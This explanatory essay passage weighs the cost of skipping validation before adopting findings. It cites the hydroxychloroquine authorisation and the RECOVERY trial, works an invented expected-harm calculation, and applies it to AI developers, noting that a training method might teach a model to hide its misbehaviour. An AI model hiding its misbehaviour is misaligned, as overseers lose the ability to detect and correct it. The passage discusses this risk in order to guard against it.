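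A shorter delay is harmful if developers adopt a wrong result. In March 2020, the American drug regulator authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for hospital patients with covid-19. RECOVERY, the trial that let British doctors adopt dexamethasone in a day, later found that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit, which gave doctors a reason to stop using it. Within 28 days, 27.0% of patients who received the drug had died, compared with 25.0% of those who received usual care. The regulator withdrew its authorisation 79 days after granting it.

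Whether to skip validation depends largely on how soon someone would notice a mistake. Suppose validation takes two months and 70% of methods pass. A good method prevents one unit of harm a month, and a bad one causes one unit a month until the developer removes it. Skipping validation gains an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units from earlier use of good methods, but loses an average of 0.3 units for each month that a bad method stays in use. Skipping is therefore worthwhile only if the developer would remove a bad method within about 4.7 months.

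These numbers are invented, but they suggest that some findings need less checking than others before developers use them. A developer can try a new filter early, because engineers can remove it within hours and users will soon complain if it blocks too much. A training method that might teach a model to hide its misbehaviour needs the full check first.

Mistakes in rules can last even longer. According to ProPublica, the Transportation Department's top lawyer told staff that AI-drafted rules only needed to be good enough. That standard might be reasonable for a rule that expires after a year unless the agency renews it.
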